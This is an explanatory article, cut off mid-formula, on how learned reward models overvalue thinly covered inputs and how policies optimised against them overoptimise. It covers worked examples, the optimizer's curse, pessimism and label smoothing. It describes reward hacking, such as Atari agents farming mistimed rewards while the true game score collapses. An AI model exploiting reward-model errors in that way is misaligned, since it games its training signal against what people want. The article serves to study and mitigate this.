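# How learned reward models come to overvalue inputs that are rare in their training data

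## Learned rewards, their training data and the policies that maximise them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output. Its developers train it on a sample of human judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same question, and then use its scores in place of human judgement. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. In RLHF, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The system being trained is called the policy, and the probabilities it gives to its possible outputs describe it completely.

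The true reward measures what people actually want, and nobody ever observes it in full. The proxy reward is the reward model's output. The two usually agree fairly well on answers like those the human judges compared. On other answers the reward model extrapolates, and the difference between the two rewards is the extrapolation error. Training can move a policy towards answers where the proxy reward is much higher than the true reward, so that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this stage overoptimisation.

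### Why developers learn a reward instead of writing one

Unlike games, most tasks have no built-in score to use as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that scrambles an egg or cleans a table. A programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula for "clean table" will often reward behaviour that people don't want. Asking a person to score every attempt is impractical because reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward model to the choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

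In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general programme that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They assumed that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour, and that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. They listed poor performance outside the training data among the known weaknesses of machine learning, but did not think it contradicted the second assumption.

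Automatic checks are also proxies, so they only partly avoid the problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps, and that the tests used to score computer code are always incomplete.

### From comparisons to a score

Later work on language models built on the procedure used for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy.

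The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to a score. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

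loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In the second case, training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so only differences between rewards matter.

The loss includes only answers that somebody compared, so the score for any other answer depends on how the reward model generalises. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the simplest reward model as a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text. In this model, an answer that no one judged gets its score from weights fitted to other answers.

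### Two ways to use the score

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the policy to raise its average proxy reward, minus a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is the policy as it stood before reward training:

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises each unit of divergence. Liu and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that maximises this objective. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

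*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the KL penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. It also proves that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then copy the reference model nearly all the time and very occasionally write an answer whose score is far too high. Its average proxy reward can be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true reward is no better than the reference model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the penalty works. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the open reward models they sampled appeared light-tailed, but they doubted that such errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

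Best-of-N needs no further training. A developer draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger N means stronger optimisation, much as a smaller β does.

### Coverage, and where the skew comes from

Coverage is how much of the reward model's training data falls in a given region of possible inputs, where an input is a prompt and an answer. A thinly covered region has few examples or none. Theorists usually define coverage relative to a particular policy. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), a dataset covers a policy if the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to that answer's share of the data never exceeds some fixed number. If a policy gives an answer a probability of 50% and that answer makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 500.

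Coverage is uneven partly because it depends on which models wrote the answers. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the team's earlier models, so the data mostly show what those models tended to write. Pooling answers from many models helps less than one might expect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models to the same everyday prompts. It used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People's preferences were spread widely over both scales, but the models' answers in English were almost all at the secular and self-expressive ends and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

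Human judges usually choose from at most four answers to a prompt. When a model wrote four answers, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Judges cannot express a preference for either kind of answer when it is missing from the set. The models could write such answers, though. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four answers with diverse values in a single request, the figures rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones.

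The choice of prompts also matters. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page. Almost 46% of these prompts asked for free-form text, 4% for a summary and 2% for information to be extracted from a text. Over 96% of the data was in English. The contractors also flagged answers with violent content, harmful advice or insults to protected groups, but such answers to customers' prompts were too rare to show significant differences between models.

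Filtering can also make some inputs rare in the training data. The InstructGPT team filtered its training prompts for personal information and told contractors to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. Both rules are sensible, but each removes some inputs of a kind that a deployed chatbot will receive. The team's limit of 200 prompts per user has the opposite effect, because it stops a few heavy users from dominating the data.

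### Why a good test score is weak protection

Developers normally check a reward model on comparisons they held back from training, but this check can miss large errors on rare answers. Suppose that 0.1% of the answers in the data fall in some region, and that the reward model scores them 10 points too high but scores everything else correctly. The average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points. The effect on accuracy is also small. Among 10,000 held-back pairs, about 20 would include an answer from the region, and getting all 20 wrong would lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. For a model that is right about 72% of the time, as InstructGPT's reward models were, accuracy on a test of that size varies by around 0.45 percentage points by chance.

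Suppose a policy uses the score, the reference model writes answers from the region 0.1% of the time, and all other answers get equal scores.

| Use of the proxy reward | Share of final answers inside the region | Average overvaluation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 13% | 1.3 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 96% | 9.6 |
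| Full maximisation, no penalty | 100% | 10 |

An error of ten points is very large on the Bradley-Terry scale, equal to odds of about 22,000 to one. But under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the error's effect on the policy depends only on its ratio to β, so an error of one point with β at 0.1 also puts 96% of the answers inside the region.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for best-of-N. They derived an upper limit on how much true reward the method can lose when the reward model has a given mean squared error over the reference model's answers. The limit includes a term that grows with the square root of the product of N and that error, and they constructed cases where the loss grows at about that rate. In the example above, the mean squared error is 0.1, so at N = 1,000 the term equals 10, and the actual overvaluation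 is 6.3. The loss can grow with N because more draws bring in rarer answers, and a low average error does little to limit the error on those answers.

Held-back data are good for detecting overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that overoptimisation is different because the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy reward is the wrong target. A test set from the same source as the training set will usually have few examples in the same regions where the training set has few. Test scores still have some use. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its accuracy scores were a strong guide to best-of-N performance, though it described good accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

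### Three claims that need separate evidence

The example assumed a large upward error in a rare region. Whether real reward models behave like this depends on three claims: that their errors are larger where data are sparse, that the errors there are upward, and that optimisation selects inputs with upward errors.

The claim about size has ordinary statistics behind it. If a developer estimated each type of answer separately, uncertainty would shrink roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, and a type that people judged 10 times would carry about 30 times the uncertainty of one they judged 10,000 times. Neural networks share information between types, though, and can do well on things they rarely saw. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though both were very rare in its training data. (That is evidence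 about the policy, so it bears on the reward model only indirectly.)

When a score is based on little data, a large error could just as easily be downward as upward, so a tendency to overvalue needs its own cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a plausible one. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and it will then overvalue answers far longer than any in that data. If shorter answers had always been better, the same process would make it undervalue long ones. The direction of the error depends on the training data, so researchers have to check it case by case.

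Taking the highest of many noisy scores favours upward errors even when errors in both directions are equally common. Shang and colleagues qualify this in two ways for reinforcement learning. In the simplest case they analyse, the training push on an answer equals its current probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. An answer that scores below that average therefore tends to lose probability, and a mistake in its score does little harm unless the answer was one of the best available. Very improbable answers also get very little push. For example, an error of 10 points on an answer with a probability of 0.1% produces an initial push of about 0.01.

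Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly change the result of training. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training goes on. So the 96% in the table is the result training would reach at the optimum, and a real run might stop well short of it. Best-of-N has no such delay, because it only has to draw the overvalued answer once.

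### Measuring the gap with a gold reward model

To test any of these claims, researchers need the true reward for the answers a policy learns to write. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that nearly all earlier studies used artificial set-ups because human ratings are expensive and arrive too slowly to follow a training run.

Gao and colleagues introduced the usual way to measure the gap between a learned reward and the true one. They treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score, and fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to 90% of those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, scored the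 resulting answers with both models, and put the scores on a common scale. The difference between the scores is the gap, which can't be measured directly with human judges. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that.

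Gao and colleagues note that this method ignores any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as a judge choosing an answer that only looks right. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to human judges, and the gold and proxy models in their experiments both had the GPT-3 architecture. The gold model is also learned, so it too has regions where its training data is sparse. If it overvalues a strange answer as much as the proxy does, the experiment shows no gap between them.

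## Three options, one of them compared only once

A gold reward model is itself learned, so it can't show exactly how far a proxy reward is from the truth. In an invented problem, the researcher sets the true rewards and can measure the error exactly. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses an invented problem small enough to solve by hand.

A policy has three options, each standing for a possible answer. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer option 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3. The reward model is a list of three scores with no features to generalise from, so every error comes from a shortage of comparisons.

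### Why a single win earns an unlimited score

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the judges' choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. This works well for options 1 and 2. Option 1 wins about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, so the best-fitting gap is log(731/269), or 1.0, which is correct. Chance typically moves this estimate by about 0.07. A gap of three points would fit the 731 wins better but the 269 losses much worse, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a moderate gap.

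Options 1 and 3 are compared only once, so no opposite result limits the gap between their scores. Suppose option 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27. The loss on that comparison is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if option 3 leads by one point, 0.007 if it leads by five and 0.00005 if it leads by ten. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so maximum likelihood gives option 3 an unlimited score. A policy that maximises the score always chooses option 3 and earns a true reward of zero. A KL penalty doesn't change this at the optimum, because e^(r/β) has no limit when r has none. In a real run the score is finite, but its size depends mostly on how long the developers train the reward model.

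If option 1 wins, which happens with probability 0.73, option 3's score falls without limit instead. This error is just as large but harmless, because option 1 was the right choice anyway.

Zhu and colleagues' overfitting theorem is a general version of this result for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons. Each of the n comparisons is between options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and otherwise between options 1 and 2. The chance that the dataset contains exactly one comparison of options 1 and 3 is at least 0.36, and the chance that option 3 wins it is at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09. With at least that probability, the fitted scores' expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. It follows that, with the same probability, a policy that fully maximises the score loses one point of true reward, the most it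 can lose in this problem.

This is consistent with the standard result that maximum likelihood converges to the true rewards as the data grow, because that result assumes each kind of comparison keeps a fixed share of the data. In the construction, the rare comparison's share shrinks as the dataset grows, so the expected number of such comparisons stays at one. Language data probably behave more like this, since a larger dataset usually includes new kinds of prompts and answers as well as more examples of the old ones.

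### Ten rare options

With one rare option, the policy goes wrong 27% of the time. Suppose instead that there are ten rare options, all with a true reward of zero, and that judges compare each of them once with option 1. These ten comparisons make up 1% of the dataset. Option 1 wins all ten with probability 0.73^10, or about 0.04, so at least one rare option wins with probability of about 0.96.

A few more comparisons help less than one might expect. A rare option gets a higher score than option 1 whenever it wins more than half of their comparisons, and this happens quite often in small samples:

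| Comparisons of each rare option with option 1 | Chance that a given rare option outscores option 1 | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 96% |
| 3 | 18% | 86% |
| 9 | 7% | 49% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 6% |

With three comparisons each, the chance that at least one of the ten gets an unlimited score is only 18%. The policy still makes the wrong choice 86% of the time, because a modest error is enough to rank a bad option first.

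### A thousand actions and one good one

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which the learner sees rewards directly instead of comparisons. Each of 1,000 actions gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with 99% probability, and each of the others gives 1 with 1% probability. The dataset records 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. A naive learner picks the action with the highest average reward in the dataset.

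The first action's average reward is about 0.99. It equals 1 only if all 10,000 tries are rewarded, and the probability of that is about 2 × 10^−44. Each of the other 999 actions has an average of either 0 or 1, and the chance that none of them is rewarded is about 4 × 10^−5. The learner therefore almost always picks an action that is rewarded 1% of the time, even though over 90% of the data comes from an action that is rewarded about 99% of the time.

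Buckman and colleagues admit that this looks contrived, but argue that ordinary tasks resemble it. When a task has many situations, the learner is choosing between whole policies, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. The data often come from a few similar policies, such as those of human experts. Good policies are also rare, so a policy that looks good by chance is probably bad.

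Rare options are not generally overvalued in either example. The estimates for about ten of the 999 rare actions are 0.99 too high, and the rest are 0.01 too low. On average these errors cancel exactly. In the three-option problem, the error on option 3 is more often downward than upward. Large errors and selection are therefore enough to produce a bad policy, even without a general upward bias.

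Buckman and colleagues proved a general limit on how much true reward a learner can lose by maximising a proxy. The loss is at most the sum of two quantities:

1. the smallest value, over all options, of (best true reward − option's true reward) + (option's true reward − option's score)
2. the largest value, over all options, of (option's score − option's true reward)

The first quantity is small if even one good option has a score that isn't much too low, whereas the second is small only if no option has a score that is much too high. In the 1,000-action example, the first action keeps the first quantity close to zero, but the second quantity is 0.99 and the actual loss is 0.98.

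### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this selection effect in a 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, states it as a theorem. Let μ_i be the true value of option i and V_i an estimate of it. Assume that each estimate is unbiased, so that over many repetitions of the study V_i would average μ_i. If k is the option with the highest estimate, then:

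average of (V_k − μ_k) ≥ 0

The proof compares k, the option with the highest estimate, with b, the option that is truly best. By these definitions, V_k is at least V_b and μ_k is at most μ_b, so V_k − μ_k is at least V_b − μ_b. The option b is the same in every repetition and its estimate is unbiased, so V_b − μ_b averages zero, and V_k − μ_k therefore averages at least zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average overestimate is above zero whenever there is some chance of choosing wrongly.

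The effect can be large. Suppose all options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though by less than the 2006 paper reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Errors shared by all the options also reduce the effect, because they move every estimate in the same direction.

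Unequal precision makes the problem worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes ten bidders competing for an item worth the same to each of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if all nine others guess too low, about once in 500 auctions. An answer that judges have compared thousands of times is at a similar disadvantage against equally good answers that they have hardly compared.

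The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. That is right when the estimates are equally precise and nothing else favours one option, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet. But in the three-option and 1,000-action problems, some estimates are much more precise than others, and the learner picks the wrong option and overestimates its value.

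If noise is the only problem, the learner can remove the inflation by choosing an option with one set of estimates and valuing it with a second set from independent data, although this doesn't improve the choice itself. The method can fail when the model can't fit the true relationship. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where historical treatments are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 and the fitted model is a straight line. The line predicts a large benefit at the most extreme treatment, where the real benefit is zero. The model can still be very accurate on average over the historical data, and splitting the data doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues attribute overoptimisation in their examples to noise, but accept that systematic errors of this kind may also contribute.

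### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a prior probability distribution for the true values and a description of how noisy the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give a posterior mean for each option, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest one. This pulls each estimate towards the prior, and pulls noisy estimates furthest. If the prior is correct, the chosen option is worth its posterior mean on average, so the decision maker isn't systematically disappointed. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that, on average, the choices are at least as good as those made from the raw estimates.

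In the 1,000-action example, even a crude prior works. Suppose the learner starts by treating every payment rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior mean is then 0.99 for the first action, 0.67 for a rare action that paid on its only try, and 0.33 for one that didn't, so the learner picks the first action. The estimates for the rare actions are still far too high because the prior was wrong about them. A hierarchical prior, which is partly estimated from the data, would do better, since only about 1% of the single tries paid.

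The size of the correction depends on how much of the variation in the estimates is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that use a language model to propose changes to themselves and then keep whichever change measures best:

average overstatement = (1 − reliability) × spread × expected maximum

Reliability is the share of the variance in the measurements that comes from real differences. The highest measurement among ten candidates is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If the reliability is 0.5, half of that lead comes, on average, from measurement error.

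Choosing the prior is difficult, and Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions are supposed to come from. In the three-option problem, the prior can determine which option ranks first. Suppose option 3 has won its single comparison, and the developer's prior for each reward is a normal distribution centred on zero. Option 1 has the highest posterior mean if the prior's standard deviation is below about 0.8, and option 3 does if it is higher. A developer who expects large differences between options would have good reason to gamble on option 3, since a win over the best-known option is some evidence of quality. As the prior widens, the estimates approach those of maximum likelihood.

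### Subtracting a confidence width

Pessimism avoids the need for a full prior. Instead of ranking options by their estimates, the learner ranks them by a value that each option very probably exceeds. In a simplified form:

adjusted score = fitted score − c / √(number of comparisons)

The constant c sets how cautious the learner is. The width shrinks as an option is compared more often, so with the same c, an option compared once loses 100 times as much as an option compared 10,000 times. The full formula for pessimistic maximum likelihood, which Zhu and colleagues take from earlier work, also accounts for which options the judges compared with each other.

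The method solves the 1,000-action problem easily. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from the truth, gives the width. If each action may have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being overestimated by more than the width, the width is 0.024 for 10,000 tries and 2.4 for one try. Subtracting it gives the first action an adjusted score of about 0.97, while a rare action that was rewarded on its one try gets −1.4.

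Buckman and colleagues point out that the penalty must differ between options, because subtracting the same constant from every estimate changes nothing. They also show that keeping a policy close to the one that produced the data is a crude form of pessimism, because it treats every departure as equally uncertain, however much data there is about it. They prove that a learner using this method may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data.

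In the three-option problem, subtracting a width doesn't work on its own, because option 3's fitted score is unlimited and subtracting any finite number leaves it unlimited. The mathematical guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood therefore requires a limit on the size of the scores. If the developer caps option 3's lead over option 1 at five points, the simplified formula puts option 1 first only when c is more than about 5.2. The guarantee also requires the best option to keep at least some fixed share of the comparisons.

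Zhu and colleagues tested pessimistic maximum likelihood on larger versions of their problem, with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 options. It overfitted and overoptimised, as ordinary maximum likelihood did. They suggest that this happened because the scores had no cap. They did only one random run for each setting, and they note that the results depend heavily on which comparisons are in the sample. For neural networks, confidence widths are also difficult to calculate and take a lot of computation.

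### Stopping early and softening the labels

Training briefly gives some of the same protection. Zhu and colleagues proved that if all scores start equal, then after one step of gradient descent each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-option problem, if option 3 wins its comparison, this difference is typically +461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and +1 for option 3, so option 1 ranks first by a wide margin. This helps explain why developers often train reward models for only one epoch, or one pass through the data.

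The scores after one step are poor estimates of quality, though. An option that wins 60% of 10,000 comparisons gets +2,000, while one that wins 90% of 1,000 gets only +800. Option 3 also finishes far above option 2, although their true rewards are equal. Early stopping leaves a rare option near its starting score, in the middle of the ranking, whereas pessimism would push it towards the bottom.

Iterative data smoothing is Zhu and colleagues' attempt to train for longer without losing this protection. Each comparison starts with a hard label, which is 1 if the first option won and 0 if the second did. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

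1. It adjusts the scores slightly to fit the current labels.
2. It moves each label part of the way towards the probability that the new scores imply, so that the label becomes soft, for example 0.8 instead of 1.

The gap between two options' scores moves at a rate proportional to how often judges compared them, but every label moves at the same rate. The scores for options 1 and 2 move quickly, so the gap between them reaches about 1.0 while the labels are still nearly hard. The label for options 1 and 3 softens before their scores have moved much, and a label close to one half does little to push the scores apart.

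We can calculate the result for the pair compared only once by treating it on its own and assuming very small steps. If the label moves ten times as fast as the gap, option 3's lead settles at 0.05 points. If they move at the same speed, the lead settles at 0.4. If the label moves a thousand times more slowly, the lead reaches 5.2, so whether the method works depends on the speeds chosen.

The labels for common pairs soften too, but more slowly relative to their scores. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the algorithm runs forever, it can settle only where every option has the same score. In their equations, β is the fraction by which a label moves in each round. When β times the number of rounds reaches 1, the gap between options 1 and 2 has fallen from 1.0 to about 0.55. Developers therefore have to stop the algorithm in time, as they do with ordinary training. They also tried a version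 in which the true rewards are a stable solution, but it performed worse in preliminary tests.

Zhu and colleagues had better evidence from language models. They used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss under smoothing kept falling. They then trained a policy of 125 million parameters against each reward model. Overoptimisation set in within a few thousand steps with ordinary reward models, but the gold reward rose throughout training with smoothed ones. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two kinds of reward model had similar test accuracy but produced policies with clearly different gold rewards. These tests don't show that the improvement came from better handling of rare answers, because Zhu and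 colleagues didn't report results separately for thinly covered answers. Soft labels can help for other reasons, such as reducing the influence of noisy judgements in general.

### Good options that happen to be rare

Pessimism will reject an excellent option if there is too little evidence for it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an exact example in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*. Judges always prefer option 3 to option 2, and option 2 to option 1. They compare options 1 and 2 very often, options 2 and 3 rarely but at least once, and options 1 and 3 never. The options' scores must stay within fixed limits.

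Within those limits, a wide gap between options 1 and 2 improves the fit on most of the data, which leaves little room to score option 3 above option 2. If the first comparison is more than about 40 times as common as the second, maximum likelihood ranks option 2 first, even though option 3 has won every comparison it was in. Pessimism makes this worse by subtracting more from option 3's score. Kim and colleagues instead use linear programming to find scores that agree with every observed choice, so a single win is enough to rank option 3 first.

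That works because their judges never make mistakes. In the problem that Zhu and colleagues describe, option 3 also wins its only comparison, against the leading option, but only by luck, so a rule that agrees with every choice would rank a bad option first. The evidence about option 3 may be identical in the two problems, and no method can tell them apart from one comparison. The better rule therefore depends on how often the judges make mistakes and how many rare options are good.

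Whether to switch to a rare option that has won a single comparison depends on how many rare options are good. Suppose the best well-tested option has a true reward of 1, and each rare option has a true reward of either 2 or 0. A good rare option would beat the well-tested one in 73% of comparisons, and a bad one in 27%. Switching to a rare option after one win is worthwhile on average only if more than 27% of rare options are good. If 10% are good, the winner is good with probability 0.23, and switching loses about half a point on average. Pessimism is therefore a sensible default when good options are scarce, as Buckman and colleagues believe they usually are, but a poor one when the data lack a common kind of good answer.

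Collecting better data avoids having to guess. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) chooses each new comparison by how much it would narrow the range of plausible rewards, measured by the determinant of the information matrix. This determinant is a standard summary of how precisely the data determine all the unknown quantities together. In the three-option problem, when the determinant is calculated at the true rewards, one more comparison of options 1 and 2 raises it by 0.1%, and one more comparison of options 1 and 3 doubles it, so the method would select a comparison involving option 3 next.

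Liu and colleagues combine this with pessimism. In one of their simulations, the reward estimates became more accurate as comparisons accumulated, but a policy that simply maximised the estimated reward did not improve. They proved that the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks to zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer knows how reliable each judge is. The method can also choose only among answers already collected, so it can't get judgments on a good answer that no model has written.

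## Atari agents trained against a frozen reward model

Video games are a convenient test of learned rewards because the game's own score can serve as the true reward. Researchers hide the score from the agent (the policy that plays the game) and use it to measure results. The options in the three-option problem are fixed, but a game-playing agent produces new behaviour as it learns, including behaviour that no one has judged.

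### Pong with early labels only

In their main experiments on Atari games, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the agent's play and refitting the reward model throughout training. To test whether the timing of the comparisons mattered, they also tried collecting them all at the beginning. Both versions used about 5,500 comparisons per game. A program judged the comparisons using the game score, so human error can't explain the difference between the two versions.

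The version with only early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations the agent encounters change during training, so a reward model fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true reward.

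The first clips came from an untrained agent that would have missed most balls, so they probably showed many lost points but very few winning shots or long rallies. The reward model seems to have learned to penalize misses but not to reward winning points. At least part of the error was therefore that the model undervalued something rare, which fits the earlier point that sparse data can produce errors in either direction.

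### A new agent and an old reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a reward model trained on much better data can also fail. Their agents learned nine games from recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips, most of them again judged automatically from the game score. The researchers collected 500 comparisons at the start and the rest over 50 million steps of play. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

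The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the start might have helped it learn faster. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the proxy reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. Gao and colleagues later measured this kind of divergence in language models.

Ibarz and colleagues posted videos of the agents' behaviour, which they attribute to imprecisely timed rewards. A comparison shows only which clip is better overall, so a reward model can place the reward for an event a little too early and still fit the data. If the model rewards the agent for approaching a key instead of for taking it, the agent can collect the reward repeatedly by walking up to the key, backing away and returning, without scoring a point.

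The first agent avoided these loopholes because the comparisons came from its own play, though they covered at most 340,000 of its 50 million steps. A new agent makes different random choices early on and reaches situations that the first agent never produced, so no one has judged them. If the proxy reward is too high in those situations, training makes the agent reach them more often, and no new judgements correct the error.

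The new agent also had more time to find a weakness in the reward model. It trained against one version for 50 million steps, whereas the model in the original run stayed fixed for only 100,000 steps at a time. Ibarz and colleagues didn't measure how much the exploits differed from the judged clips, so the experiment can't show how much of the collapse came from new situations and how much from longer optimisation.

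A reward model's good agreement with the game score on the old agent's play did little to prevent failures when a new agent was trained against it. In Hero, the proxy reward tracked the game score well over stretches of 1,000 steps, or about a minute. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's training loss was fairly close to the lowest value that the labels allowed. Both games award points rarely, so many of the labeled pairs contained no points in either clip and gave little information.

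### A wrong reward that still produces a good policy

Large extrapolation errors are sometimes harmless. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied a game in which an agent moves around a small grid and earns one point for reaching a goal block, which appears at random in one of two corners. They fitted a reward model directly to the true rewards for an expert player's moves, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

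The reward model closely matched the true reward on moves of this kind, but it had learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This rule worked because the agent covers the goal block when it reaches it. Michaud and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel affected the model's output, guessed the rule from the result, and tested their guess on images they had edited by hand.

| Situation after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
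|---|---|---|
| One goal, agent on it | 1 | about 1 |
| One goal, agent elsewhere | 0 | about 0 |
| Goal removed from the game | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one | 1 | about 0 |
| Two goals, agent on neither | 0 | slightly negative |
| Many goals, agent on one | 1 | negative |

In a game with two goals, the learned reward was wrong whether or not the agent was on a goal. A policy trained on it still earned almost the same true reward as one trained on the true reward. Each visible goal block seems to lower the learned reward, so covering one still raises it. The errors lowered the learned reward for both good and bad moves without changing which ranked higher.

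The same reward model could fail badly in a slightly different game. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The agent would head for that object and earn a true reward of zero. The reward model would overvalue an empty grid in either game, but the error does harm only if the agent can empty the grid.

An extrapolation error therefore matters when it changes which of the behaviours within the agent's reach has the highest total score. A standard theorem describes one kind of error that never does this. Suppose that, for a move from state s to state s′, the error is:

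learned reward − true reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

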